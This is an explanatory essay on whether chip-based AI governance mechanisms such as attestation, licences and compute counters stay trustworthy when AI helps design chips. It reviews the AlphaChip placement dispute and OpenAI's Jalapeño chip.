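# Whether Hardware-Based AI Governance Survives AI Systems That Design Chips

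## How a chip is designed and what oversight built into it would do

Hardware-based AI governance is a family of proposals for overseeing artificial intelligence through the chips that train and run it. These chips would have features that let a government or another outside party check where a chip is, measure how much it computes, or stop it from working without permission. Such a feature is usually called a hardware-enabled mechanism. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses the term for any secure component in an AI chip, or in the hardware around it, that helps restrict the chip's use or verify that its users follow the rules.

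AI systems now help design chips, which complicates relying on oversight built into the hardware. Suppose a regulator limits how much computation a company may use to train a model, and relies on a small circuit in each of the company's chips to keep count. Suppose also that an AI system wrote part of the circuit's code, another program arranged the circuit on the silicon, and a language model drafted some of the tests it passed. If the count is wrong, the regulator can't reliably enforce the limit. The regulator already had to trust the chip company, its design software, the factory and whoever holds the chip's secret keys. Now it must also trust either the output of the AI tools or the checks that people and software ran on that output.

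### From specification to working chip

To illustrate the design steps, suppose a chip should run at full speed only while it holds a valid licence, a signed permission that the maker or a regulator renews from time to time.

System architects at the chip company start by writing a specification, which states in ordinary language what the chip must do, how fast it must run, and how much area and power it may use. The specification usually consists of text documents, slides and design notes, according to *LLM for EDA in Front-End Design* (2026), and language models can already help split it into modules and tighten its wording. At this stage the licence rule is a sentence or two in the specification.

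Design engineers then write register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes what the circuit does at each tick of its clock. They must make the rule exact by deciding which signal means "licence valid", what happens in the tick after the licence lapses, and what state the chip starts in when power returns. Language models can also write RTL code directly from a specification, though in mid-2026 *LLM for EDA in Front-End Design* still rated the functional correctness of such code as limited.

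The next step, synthesis, turns the RTL code into a netlist, the list of gates and the connections between them. Software does most of this work, while engineers set its targets. *AutoEDA* (2025) describes a synthesis program that translates the code into an intermediate form, simplifies it to cut delay, and maps the result onto standard cells, a library of ready-made gates that the factory supplies. Firms such as Synopsys and Cadence sell the programs for this and the later steps, known together as electronic design automation (EDA). The licence rule is now a handful of gates on a chip that may hold tens of billions of transistors, and nobody reads a netlist of that size in full.

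Physical-design engineers turn the netlist into a layout, a precise drawing of every layer of the chip. They first decide where to put the macros, which are large ready-made blocks such as memory arrays. Researchers still dispute whether AI does this step, called macro placement, better than older software. Other programs then place the remaining gates, build the network that carries the clock signal, and route the metal wires.

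Verification engineers check the design throughout this process. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) lists the main methods. Simulation feeds the design many inputs and compares its behaviour with what the engineers expect. Formal verification proves mathematically that the design has a stated property for every possible input, and equivalence checking uses the same kind of proof to show that the RTL code and the netlist behave identically. Separate checks on the layout cover timing, the factory's geometric rules and agreement with the netlist. According to estimates cited in the survey, verification accounts for 60 to 70% of a chip's development cost and schedule. In a 2024 industry study that the survey also cites, verification teams averaged more than 14 engineers at their peak, compared with about 12 designers, and the designers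 spent about half their time on verification.

At tape-out, the design company sends the finished layout to a fab, a factory that makes chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. The fab prints the layout onto silicon wafers, and engineers test the chips that come back. A mistake in the gates found only at this stage can force the design company to pay for another round of manufacturing.

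Firmware, the low-level software that a chip loads when it starts, can still be changed after the chip is sold. The chip company's own engineers normally write, sign and update it. Much of an oversight feature could be implemented in firmware. *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report from the think tank CNAS, suggests that firmware updates could bring an early version of an operating licence to chips already on sale, with no new silicon. Such updates are convenient for a regulator, but they also mean that a chip whose design passed every check at tape-out can behave differently a year later.

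### What the mechanisms are for

The case for building oversight into chips rests on the properties of computing power, or "compute". *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compared compute with the other ingredients of AI, chiefly data and algorithms, and found it easier to govern in several ways.

Compute is detectable because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in buildings that draw a great deal of power. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that there were only around 140 data centres in the largest class in 2023. Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others off it and two users cannot use the same computing power at once, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm almost for free. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed. A small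 number of companies also dominate the supply chain, so a rule can reach most of the chips if only a few firms cooperate.

These properties have limits. Better algorithms keep reducing the amount of hardware a given capability needs. A satellite image of a data centre also does not show what its chips are computing, as Sastry and colleagues concede. Hardware-enabled mechanisms should fill that second gap.

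Export control is the most immediate use. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but once a chip has left the country, officials have no reliable way to learn who has it. CNAS describes a case in which a smuggler used a shell company in Malaysia to buy 2,400 chips through a reseller, kept them in a data centre there until inspectors were satisfied, and then sent them on to China. A chip that could show roughly where it was would make this kind of smuggling harder.

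By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, though the bill was not yet law (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips, but it would not necessarily require any change to the chips themselves. In the version that a House committee passed in March, the definition of a "chip security mechanism" includes periodic on-site audits (Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

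A second use is checking compliance with domestic rules. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, set reporting thresholds. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that such rules depend on companies' self-reported figures, and that no jurisdiction has an independent technical way to check them. A trustworthy counter on the chip would provide one.

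The most ambitious use is in an agreement between states to limit training, where each side would want proof that the other was complying. The mechanisms for this use are the furthest from ready. Ansari sorted 20 mechanisms by feasibility and found that those a treaty would need most, such as on-chip metering and built-in off-switches, still require research and development.

CNAS distinguishes two jobs across these uses, verification and operating licences. In verification, a chip's user makes a claim about its use, such as how much computation a training run took, and another party can check the claim without seeing the user's code or data. An operating licence goes further by making the chip's operation depend on a key that someone must keep renewing. Both require the chip to exchange unforgeable messages with the outside world.

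### How a chip proves its identity

Digital signatures make this possible. They use a pair of keys, which are very long, mathematically linked numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and makes the public key available to everyone. The owner computes a signature from a message and the private key. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this message, because changing even one character makes the check fail.

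Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, is one example. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out from the outside how its security system operates. During manufacture, each chip receives a unique identity key, burned into tiny fuses that nobody can rewrite. Only one small security processor on the chip can read the key. The chip derives an attestation key from this and other built-in identities, and uses it to sign attestations, which are statements about its identity or the software it runs.

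Suppose that a server wants to know whether it is talking to a genuine H100. Drawing on Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* and on a developer's step list in a forum post, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, the exchange runs roughly as follows:

1. The server picks a random number and sends it to the chip. The number is new each time, so a recording of an earlier reply is useless.
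2. The chip computes a short fingerprint of the firmware it has loaded, puts this in a report with the random number, and signs the report.
3. The server obtains the chip's certificates. A certificate is a signed statement that a certain public key belongs to a certain device or company, and the chain of certificates ends with Nvidia. The server checks each link and whether Nvidia has withdrawn any of them.
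4. The server uses the chip's public key to check the signature on the report.
5. The server compares the fingerprints with the reference values that Nvidia publishes for authentic firmware.

If every check succeeds, the server has good evidence that the hardware is genuine and runs authentic firmware, which is how Nvidia describes the purpose of attestation. This evidence depends on the root of trust, the part of the chip that holds the secret keys and performs the first checks. If that part is faulty, or if someone else has the keys, the signatures don't establish that the hardware or firmware is genuine.

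The technology is improving quickly. In April 2026, Ansari considered the central limitation of Nvidia's protected mode to be that it covered only a single chip. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) described next-generation systems that extend the protection to several linked chips.

Attestation, however, depends on trust in the vendor's keys and does not show where the machine is, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes, so location verification has to add its own evidence. More importantly for AI-designed chips, the fingerprints cover firmware and settings but not the gates themselves. If the licence circuit contained a design error before tape-out, every chip of that model would carry the error and still pass attestation.

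Consumers already use devices with mechanisms of this kind. When an iPhone starts, its processor first runs code that Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* calls the hardware root of trust. The factory writes this code into read-only memory when it makes the chip, and the code includes an Apple public key for checking signatures. According to course notes from MIT PDOS, a computer systems group, if anyone but Apple has altered the next program in the start-up sequence, the signature check fails and the phone refuses to run it. Google remotely verifies the chips in its data centres, and some video games use a security chip in the player's computer to catch cheats.

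These precedents show that companies can build such features cheaply and at scale, but a regulator's position would differ from Apple's. Apple designs the phone's chip, writes its software, holds the key and decides what counts as authorised, so it need not take anyone else's word. A regulator would be relying on someone else's chip. It may also face tougher opponents, since CNAS warns that commercial versions do not usually have to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has physical access to the hardware. The US National Security Agency's Clipper chip is a discouraging precedent, because it was presented as improving security but contained a back door through which officials could read private data.

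### Two questions for a regulator

The regulator with the counting circuit needs to know whether the circuit does what it should and whether anyone outside the company can find out. Evidence on one question is often little help in answering the other.

Design tools can only partly establish that a chip design is correct. Equivalence checking can prove that a netlist matches its RTL code, but if the code implements the licence rule incorrectly, a matching netlist will contain the same error. Zheng and colleagues argue more generally that tests, repairs and even proofs can satisfy every available check without capturing the full intent of the design. Simulation may never reach a rare sequence of events, and formal verification becomes harder as the number of possible states grows. Language models now help to write the tests and formal properties as well as the code, so the same misreading of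 a specification could appear in both the code and the checks applied to it.

Customers would also be less likely to report bugs in oversight circuits, if they reported them at all. They complain when a chip multiplies wrongly, but a licence circuit that fails to stop an unlicensed chip doesn't inconvenience anyone using it.

Gu and colleagues, from IBM and Ohio State University, studied the H100's security system as outsiders. They found no full public specification, and much of the software was closed, so they intercepted messages between the driver and the chip and compared them with Nvidia's patents. They still could not say for certain which of two processors on the chip performs attestation, because a company talk pointed to one and the patents to the other. They judged that this made no difference to security, since both processors are inside the trusted boundary. But anyone who wanted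 to inspect the attestation circuit would first have to know where it was.

The US government can press an American chip company for its RTL code, netlist and test results. But a foreign government that had signed a treaty would have much less leverage, and the company would have trade secrets to protect. Even a flawless counter would do little for such a treaty if the other side could confirm it only by asking the manufacturer.

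## Benchmark experiments on AI placement of chip blocks

Outsiders have spent years trying to check one AI chip-design program, Google's AlphaChip. It does macro placement, which means positioning a chip's large blocks. Google published the method in *Nature* in 2021, released code for it in 2022 under the name Circuit Training, and named it AlphaChip in 2024. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, have run the released code on public circuits and compared its results with those of older software and human designers. Their findings are much less favourable to AlphaChip than Google's own.

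The position of the macros determines how far signals have to travel, and long wires slow a chip down and waste power. Engineers cannot judge a placement just by looking at it, because the small gates and the wiring still have to fit around the macros. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021), the *Nature* paper that introduced the method, reports that design software can take up to 72 hours to evaluate one placement.

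### How AlphaChip works

AlphaChip is a neural network, but not a language model. Google trained it by reinforcement learning, in which the network makes a series of choices, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to make choices that earn high rewards.

Engineers divide a chip into dozens of sections, such as a memory controller, and they call these blocks too. Each has its own netlist and can contain hundreds of macros. AlphaChip lays out one block at a time, in roughly these steps:

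1. The program lays a grid over the block's area. The network can choose among up to 128 by 128 cells.
2. It groups the standard cells, which can number in the millions, into clusters, so that there are fewer pieces to handle.
3. It places the macros one at a time. For each macro, the network takes in the netlist and the positions of the macros already on the grid, and assigns a probability to every cell. The program rules out cells where the macro would break a hard limit.
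4. Once all the macros are down, an older method positions the clusters by treating the wires between components as springs.
5. The program computes the reward. Every move except the last has a reward of zero.
6. A learning algorithm adjusts the network, and the next attempt begins.

The final reward is:

reward = −(wirelength + λ × congestion + γ × density)

Wirelength is an estimate because no wires exist yet. Congestion estimates how badly the wires will crowd one another, and density measures how tightly the components fill each part of the area. Mirhoseini and colleagues set both weights, λ and γ, to 0.01. The expression in brackets is the proxy cost, a quick estimate used in place of days of evaluation. The layout with the lowest proxy cost gets the highest reward.

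Placing 1,000 clusters on a grid of 1,000 cells allows more than 10^2,500 arrangements, compared with about 10^360 positions in Go. Google pre-trained the network on other blocks so that it would not start each search from nothing. The researchers first taught part of it to predict the reward of 10,000 example placements. For their main results, they then trained the whole network on 20 blocks for 48 hours and fine-tuned it on each of five test blocks for up to six hours. In a separate test on Ariane, an open-source processor, the pre-trained network settled on a good layout more than 30 hours sooner than one that started from scratch.

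### What Google reported in 2021

Mirhoseini and colleagues claimed that their method took under six hours to produce layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics", a task they said took human designers months. They also reported that Google had used the layouts in a forthcoming Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), its own AI chip.

The five test blocks came from TPUs. AlphaChip's advantage over the human layouts was clearest in worst slack. Slack is the time a signal has to spare before the next clock tick, and it is negative when the signal arrives late. AlphaChip did better on the signal with the least slack in all five blocks, but it reduced the total lateness of all late signals in only two. It used less wire in three blocks and less power in three, and most of the differences were a few per cent. AlphaChip's layouts are therefore better described as "comparable"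 to the human ones than as "superior".

The six-hour figure also excludes pre-training, which took 20 machines 48 hours, or 960 machine-hours. Fine-tuning one block took at most 96 machine-hours. *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (Markov 2024), a long critique by a chip-design researcher, includes this omission among many complaints. The omission matters less for a company that designs dozens of similar blocks, since it can pre-train once and reuse the result. Markov also points out that Google's paper did not describe the human designers' qualifications or how hard they had tried, and that five blocks are few when timing results vary so much from run to run. Google did not release the TPU blocks, so nobody outside the company could repeat the main comparison.

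### The San Diego experiments

*Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) provided an open version of parts of Google's AlphaChip method that the company had kept closed, and compared the method with its rivals. It concluded that human experts and an old search technique usually did better. AlphaChip's lead authors objected to almost every aspect of the experiment, so the group ran it again. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2025) gives the new results. A journal accepted the paper in December 2025.

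They used three open-source circuits: Ariane, with 133 macros, BlackParrot, with 220, and MemPool Group, with 324. They built each in three manufacturing technologies, labelled 45, 12 and 7 nanometres, which made nine test cases. For each case they obtained layouts from several sources:

- AlphaChip trained from scratch.
- AlphaChip fine-tuned from a checkpoint, the saved state of a network that Google had pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks and released in August 2024.
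- Simulated annealing, the old search technique.
- RePlAce, an academic program from San Diego itself.
- A commercial macro placer from Cadence.
- Human experts from IBM, ETH Zurich and San Diego.

Simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s, starts with some layout and makes many small random changes, such as swapping two macros or shifting one. It keeps the changes that improve the layout's score, and early on it also keeps some that worsen it, which helps it avoid getting stuck on a mediocre layout. The team ran 80 of these searches in parallel. Nine times in each run, the program replaced all the other layouts with copies of the best eight.

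The researchers trained AlphaChip for 400 rounds in most cases, twice the number recommended in Google's instructions. They then ran every layout through Cadence's full process, including detailed routing of the wires, and measured the result. Google's 2021 figures were measured before detailed routing.

Annealing had the lowest proxy cost in six of the nine cases, and AlphaChip had the lowest in the other three, two of them with the released checkpoint. Annealing also needed less routed wire than fine-tuned AlphaChip in seven cases. Fine-tuned AlphaChip beat annealing on total slack in six of the nine cases by the authors' count, although the rows of their results table seem to give five.

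A small lead in timing means little for either method, because results vary so much from run to run. In nine from-scratch AlphaChip runs on the 7-nanometre Ariane, total slack ranged from −60 to −355 nanoseconds. The average was −160, compared with −94 for ten annealing runs.

Cadence's program produced the least routed wire in eight of the nine cases, and in the ninth it used 2% more than annealing. On the two larger circuits, human experts beat fine-tuned AlphaChip on the final measurements in five of six cases.

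The methods differed far more in computing effort than in quality. For BlackParrot at 45 nanometres, fine-tuned AlphaChip used about 21,507 CPU-hours, with each graphics processor (GPU) counted as ten ordinary processors. Annealing used 896 CPU-hours and the Cadence program used 2.64. At the cloud prices Cheng and colleagues quote, the AlphaChip run would cost roughly $2,100 and the annealing run $36. Google can afford $2,100 for a better layout of a TPU block, so the cost matters only if the layout isn't better.

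### A better score and a worse layout

The same BlackParrot case shows how the proxy cost can mislead. Google's engineers had advised the San Diego team on the weights, and the cost in these experiments was:

proxy cost = wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

For fine-tuned AlphaChip, this gives 0.066 + 0.5 × 0.755 + 0.5 × 1.053 = 0.970. For the human layout, it gives 0.054 + 0.5 × 1.158 + 0.5 × 1.260 = 1.263. Lower is better, and AlphaChip's score is 23% lower than the human layout's.

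After routing, however, the human layout had 25.9 million micrometres of wire, or about 26 metres, and AlphaChip's had 33.2 million. The human layout also used slightly less power and had much better timing. The full comparison, leaving out the from-scratch version of AlphaChip, looks like this:

| Layout | Proxy cost | Routed wire (million µm) | Worst slack (picoseconds) | Total slack (nanoseconds) |
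|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | −230 | −3,013 |
| AlphaChip, fine-tuned | 0.970 | 33.2 | −230 | −1,487 |
| Cadence | 1.024 | 23.1 | −144 | −356 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 | −191 | −868 |
| Human | 1.263 | 25.9 | −97 | −322 |

Annealing had the best proxy cost in the table but the worst total slack. The human layout had the best total slack, despite having the worst proxy cost.

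The weights in the cost function may explain this. Density and congestion add about 0.305 less to the cost of AlphaChip's layout than to that of the human layout, while estimated wirelength adds only 0.012 more. A program can therefore lower its cost a lot by spreading components out, because the longer wires add little to it. The cost function also leaves out timing. The lower congestion estimate brought little benefit, since all the BlackParrot layouts finished routing without breaking the factory's rules.

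BlackParrot may not be representative, so the researchers also looked at 30 AlphaChip layouts of the 7-nanometre Ariane, all with a proxy cost below 1.0. They calculated the rank correlation between the proxy cost and each final measurement, where 1 means that both put the layouts in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.40 for routed wire, 0.32 for power and 0.09 for total slack. If two of these layouts were picked at random, the one with the lower proxy cost would have less wire about 70% of the time, but better total slack only about 55% of the time.

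Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, defend the proxy cost. They argue that machine learning often relies on measures only weakly related to the real goal, as when developers get useful systems by training language models to guess the next word. They also criticise the earlier San Diego correlation study for using a single 45-nanometre circuit and only layouts that already had a low proxy cost. They cite another placement program, AutoDMP, whose developers found that similar measures did correlate with final results.

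This is a reasonable defence of using a proxy to reject terrible layouts, but a weaker defence of using one to choose between good layouts, which takes up much of a long search. The problem is not specific to AI, since annealing minimised the same cost and produced worse timing. A program that searches hard will find layouts that do well on whatever its designers measured, but these layouts often do worse on what the designers left out, and this proxy cost leaves out both security and timing.

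### The case for AlphaChip

In November 2024, Goldie and colleagues replied to the first San Diego study and Markov's critique, arguing that the San Diego group had not run the method that *Nature* published. They compared this to testing a version of AlphaGo that had never seen a game of Go and concluding that it was bad at Go. The reassessment addressed their objections one by one.

| Objection | What the reassessment did | What is still open |
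|---|---|---|
| The team did no pre-training. | It fine-tuned Google's released checkpoint, and also pre-trained its own versions for some circuits. | The team had no large archive of related blocks to train on, as Google has. |
| It used 26 data-collecting processes instead of 512, and 8 GPUs instead of 16. | It raised the processes to 256 and allowed more time. It kept 8 GPUs, citing a Google paper that recommends that set-up. | The hardware is still half of what Google used. |
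| It stopped training too early. | It doubled the training rounds and repeated runs that failed. | From-scratch training still failed on one of the nine cases. |
| Its 45- and 12-nanometre circuits were out of date. | It added 7-nanometre versions, and Google's own 7-nanometre Ariane. | Google's TPU blocks remain private. |
| It rewrote parts of Google's code. | It scored all final layouts with Google's own program. | Little. |
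| It compared AlphaChip with commercial software released later. | It also tried two Cadence versions that predate the *Nature* paper, with similar results. | It did this for one circuit only. |
| Nobody had peer-reviewed the study. | A journal put the new version through two rounds of review. | Nothing. |

Most of these objections have been fully answered, but the one about pre-training is harder to settle. Cheng and colleagues consider it fully answered too. On Ariane, the San Diego team found that pre-trained networks took about as long as untrained ones to reach a good layout, whereas Google engineers had reported a fivefold difference. But the team's own training sets consisted of flipped and shifted copies of the same circuit, and when it tried a more varied set on MemPool Group, training failed. The released checkpoint did better than the team's own versions. According to The Decoder's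 *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip*, Google's researchers recommend that users pre-train on blocks from their own application, which a university group with three public circuits can hardly do.

Pre-training clearly helped in one experiment. Google had used AlphaChip in production on blocks with more than 500 macros, according to an addendum that *Nature* published in September 2024. The San Diego team therefore joined four copies of Google's Ariane into a circuit with 532 macros. Training from scratch failed on this circuit, but the released pre-trained checkpoint produced a working layout after 189 hours. Annealing took 10 hours and reached a slightly lower proxy cost (0.693 against 0.707), and its estimated wirelength was 12% shorter. The team could not fully route the circuit because Google's files lack the necessary timing and layout data.

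The new results support Google on one point, the use of positions from a commercial tool to group standard cells. Critics had discovered this step in the 2021 experiments, and the first San Diego study found that it could cut wire length by up to 10%. Goldie and colleagues left the step out on one TPU block and saw no loss. Markov dismissed a similar test in the addendum because it covered a single undisclosed block. But when Cheng and colleagues repeated their own experiment with the newer code on the 7-nanometre Ariane, the step made hardly any difference there either.

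The reassessment's main comparison also does not test AlphaChip in its best configuration, which uses DREAMPlace, a newer program that Google now recommends for positioning the standard cells. The San Diego team left DREAMPlace out because it wanted to test the claims of the 2021 paper, and it published a limited trial of the combination separately. The main comparison is therefore strong evidence about the method in *Nature*, but weaker evidence about what Google's engineers use today.

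### Use in real chips

Google's best argument may be that it builds chips with AlphaChip. Goldie and colleagues count 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p, 25 in Trillium, the next generation, and seven in Google's Axion processor, an ordinary data-centre chip. Google DeepMind's 2024 announcement, *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, adds that the layouts had shorter average wirelength than the TPU team's in all three TPU generations, and that the Taiwanese chip company MediaTek has extended the method for its most advanced chips.

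Markov suggested that Google might be "dogfooding", or using its own product on unimportant blocks even though better products exist. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd because the TPU is a multibillion-dollar project and its engineers took a long time to trust the layouts, even after the measurements favoured them. Goldie and colleagues are probably right that engineers would not knowingly put bad layouts into such a chip. But a layout can be good enough to manufacture without being better than what Cadence's program would have produced in twenty minutes.

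Google privately compared AlphaChip with two leading commercial programs in May 2020. Engineers ranked anonymous layouts of 20 TPU blocks, and seven experts reviewed the rankings before anyone learned which method had made which layout. AlphaChip beat one program by 13 blocks to 4, with 3 ties, and the other by 15 to 1, with 4 ties. Goldie and colleagues say the vendors' licences forbid them to publish more.

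These results are hard to reconcile with San Diego's, where the Cadence program used less wire than AlphaChip in every case. Perhaps AlphaChip suits TPU blocks particularly well, especially after pre-training on earlier ones. Markov suspects that those blocks are less tightly packed than most commercial designs, which would make them easier to lay out. Public results on standard test circuits would help narrow down the explanation, but Google hasn't supplied them. *Updates Spark Uproar*, an article in Communications of the ACM (Association for Computing Machinery), reports that Google and DeepMind provided none when the magazine asked in 2024. In the same article, Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, said that the research community could neither verify Google's claims nor call them wrong.

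### Retraction, lawsuit and investigations

The argument began inside Google, where a group of employees wrote "Stronger Baselines", a paper comparing AlphaChip with improved versions of older methods on 17 public circuits and 20 TPU blocks. The paper found that two alternatives based on basic software beat the AI, as Inquirer's *Google faces internal battle over AI research on speeding chip design* reported at the time. Google had refused to approve the paper, which appeared online without authors' names in 2022. Goldie and colleagues say that an independent committee within the company found that the experiments did not support the paper's conclusions. They also say they gave the committee scripts with which AlphaChip beat the improved annealing method.

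Google fired Satrajit Chatterjee, an engineer who worked on the paper, in 2022, and he sued for wrongful termination. His complaint alleges fraud in the AlphaChip research. In reply, Goldie and colleagues cite a sworn statement by a Google investigator, whom Chatterjee reportedly told that he suspected fraud but had no evidence of it. The case was still before a California court in March 2023 (Communications of the ACM, 2023), and the court later declined to dismiss it. That ruling allowed Chatterjee's retaliation claim to proceed but did not decide whether anyone had committed fraud.

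Andrew Kahng, one of the leaders of the San Diego work, reviewed the 2021 paper for *Nature* and wrote an admiring commentary to accompany it. He had also helped create RePlAce, one of the programs that Google claimed AlphaChip beat. On 20 September 2023, *Nature* added a note to the paper that others had questioned its performance claims and that the editors were investigating. The journal retracted Kahng's commentary the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023).

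*Nature* did not retract the paper itself. According to Goldie and colleagues, the journal finished its investigation in April 2024, and an editor told them that there was "little that actually needs correcting". In September 2024 the editors cleared the paper by removing the warning, and published the addendum, which explains more of the method. The addendum still did not give outsiders the TPU blocks they would need to repeat the main experiment.

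Markov's critique is now under investigation too. By 2026 ACM had attached an expression of concern to the article, announcing an inquiry into its content and the transparency of its disclosures. Goldie and colleagues had complained that Markov did not tell readers he was a co-author of "Stronger Baselines", a study he was assessing, or that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. The expression of concern warns readers but is not a finding against the article. It does not affect the San Diego measurements, because Markov's article contains no new experiments. Several outside researchers, including one of the journal's reviewers, have repeated San Diego's annealing results.

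Hardly anyone in this dispute is neutral. AlphaChip's lead authors have since founded a chip-design company, Ricursive, and their co-author Jeff Dean is Google's chief scientist. Reproducible results therefore deserve more weight than accounts of private tests, and most reproducible results favour the critics.

### What the dispute means for oversight circuits

The dispute over layout quality matters little to a regulator relying on a licence circuit, because a placement program moves blocks without changing their logic. If AlphaChip places an AI chip's macros badly, the chip will have longer wires and may run slower or use more power, but the gates that implement the licence rule will still match the netlist. A signal that arrives too late can make a correct circuit produce the wrong output, but the usual checks before tape-out cover both timing and agreement with the netlist, whichever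 program placed the macros.

Placing a chip's blocks is a different job from writing its circuits, so AlphaChip's successes do not show that AI can write a sound metering circuit. Its failures also do not show that a chip with an AI-generated layout is unsafe to rely on.

Outsiders' difficulty in checking Google's work is more relevant. The San Diego researchers were unusually well placed to check it. Kahng had reviewed the original paper, Google engineers answered the team's questions from April 2022, and Cadence changed its policy so that academics could publish the scripts that run its tools. Even so, the researchers had to reverse-engineer two parts of the program, because Google had released them only in a form that computers can run but people can't easily read. They never obtained the blocks Google had used for pre-training, or the TPU blocks on which it based its claims. A government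 trying to check a foreign company's chip would probably get less help.

When the San Diego team ran AlphaChip twice on the same machine, with the same circuit and starting settings, one run could succeed and the other fail. The team's annealing program gave identical results even on different processors. Even with Google's code, data and settings, an inspector might be unable to regenerate a particular AlphaChip layout to confirm where it came from, and would have to examine the layout itself.

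## What companies report about chips designed with AI

AlphaChip only positions a chip's blocks, but in 2026 several companies reported that AI had rewritten parts of a chip's logic or written all of it. These reports matter more to a regulator than AlphaChip does, because a licence rule would be part of that logic.

Almost all the evidence comes from the companies themselves. Their announcements are decent evidence that engineers use AI at a particular step. They are much weaker on how much AI contributed, because each company chooses which figures to publish. The main cases differ in how much of the work AI did and in how close the result is to a manufactured chip:

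| Design | What AI did | What people did | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jalapeño (OpenAI and Broadcom) | Explored implementations, shortened verification, redesigned arithmetic circuits | Led the design and turned it into silicon | Working samples |
| Blocks of AMD processors | Rewrote existing RTL code | Wrote the original blocks | Some changes are in a design that AMD has sent for manufacture |
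| Redwood (Architect Labs) | Wrote the RTL code, tests, formal checks and firmware | Two architects wrote the specification | Runs on a reprogrammable chip |
| Frostbite (Architect Labs) | Worked on every step from the instruction set to the final layout | Chose the test programs | Layout only |

### Jalapeño

Jalapeño is an inference chip, meaning it runs trained models rather than training new ones. OpenAI (2026) unveiled it in June with Broadcom, an American chip company. OpenAI designed the chip, Broadcom helped turn the design into silicon and supplied networking technology, and Celestica worked on the boards and racks. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) describes a similar split, with OpenAI doing the core design and Broadcom contributing specific knowledge.

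People outside these companies have seen the chip work. In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) describe watching Jalapeño run a public speed test at OpenAI's laboratory. OpenAI supplied all the performance figures, but the analysts confirmed that models running on Jalapeño did about as well on a standard set of maths problems as they did on Nvidia's chips, which is good evidence that its arithmetic works. A revised version was already in the fab by then. OpenAI planned to start using Jalapeño in data centres by the end of 2026, and the analysts expected most production to come late in 2027.

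According to OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), AI explored possible implementations, shortened the design, measurement and verification cycles, and helped optimise the arithmetic circuits. OpenAI gives separate figures only for the arithmetic circuits.

OpenAI described its models' part in the chip's design in a November post, *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*. The company began using GPT-4o on the design in early 2025, according to a Chinese news report on the post, 凤凰网's *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026). In the vector unit, which applies one operation to many numbers at once, the models changed the adders, the multipliers, the circuits that convert between number formats, and how work is spread over several clock cycles. In the matrix unit, which does the large multiplications that AI models need, they redesigned the floating-point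 and low-precision circuits.

One new multiplier took up about 15% less standard-cell area after synthesis and produced its result in one clock cycle instead of two. A new adder saved a similar area at the same speed. OpenAI estimates that the changes together reduced standard-cell area by about 13% in the vector unit and 10% in the matrix unit, and says that tests on the finished silicon confirmed the improvements. In August the company had given Shan and colleagues a figure of 8% for the vector unit and the same 10% for the matrix unit. The two vector figures may measure different things, since standard-cell area excludes memory blocks, and neither is a saving on the whole chip.

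Arithmetic circuits are well suited to AI design because everyone agrees on what a multiplier should output, software can compare the new circuit with the old one, and area is easy to measure. But a licence circuit is so small that shrinking it gains almost nothing. It is harder to decide what the circuit should do in cases such as a licence lapsing halfway through a calculation.

### Nine months or sixteen

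OpenAI says that Jalapeño went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, and believes this is the fastest development of any advanced high-performance chip of its kind. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months. Both figures can be right because they start at different points and end at the same tape-out in November 2025.

The longer count starts in mid-2024, when OpenAI began hiring the team, and the shorter one starts around February 2025. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), which covers the OpenAI engineers' presentation of the chip in August, reports that the nine months run from the initial RTL code. In the seven months or so before that, OpenAI presumably recruited engineers, chose an architecture and wrote at least part of the specification. Other companies may count that work as development time, so their schedules may not be directly comparable.

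The nine months also exclude manufacturing and testing. A summary line in the June announcement says the chip was developed "from design to production" in that time, but the text below it gives tape-out as the endpoint. In late August, OpenAI was still qualifying the chip for production.

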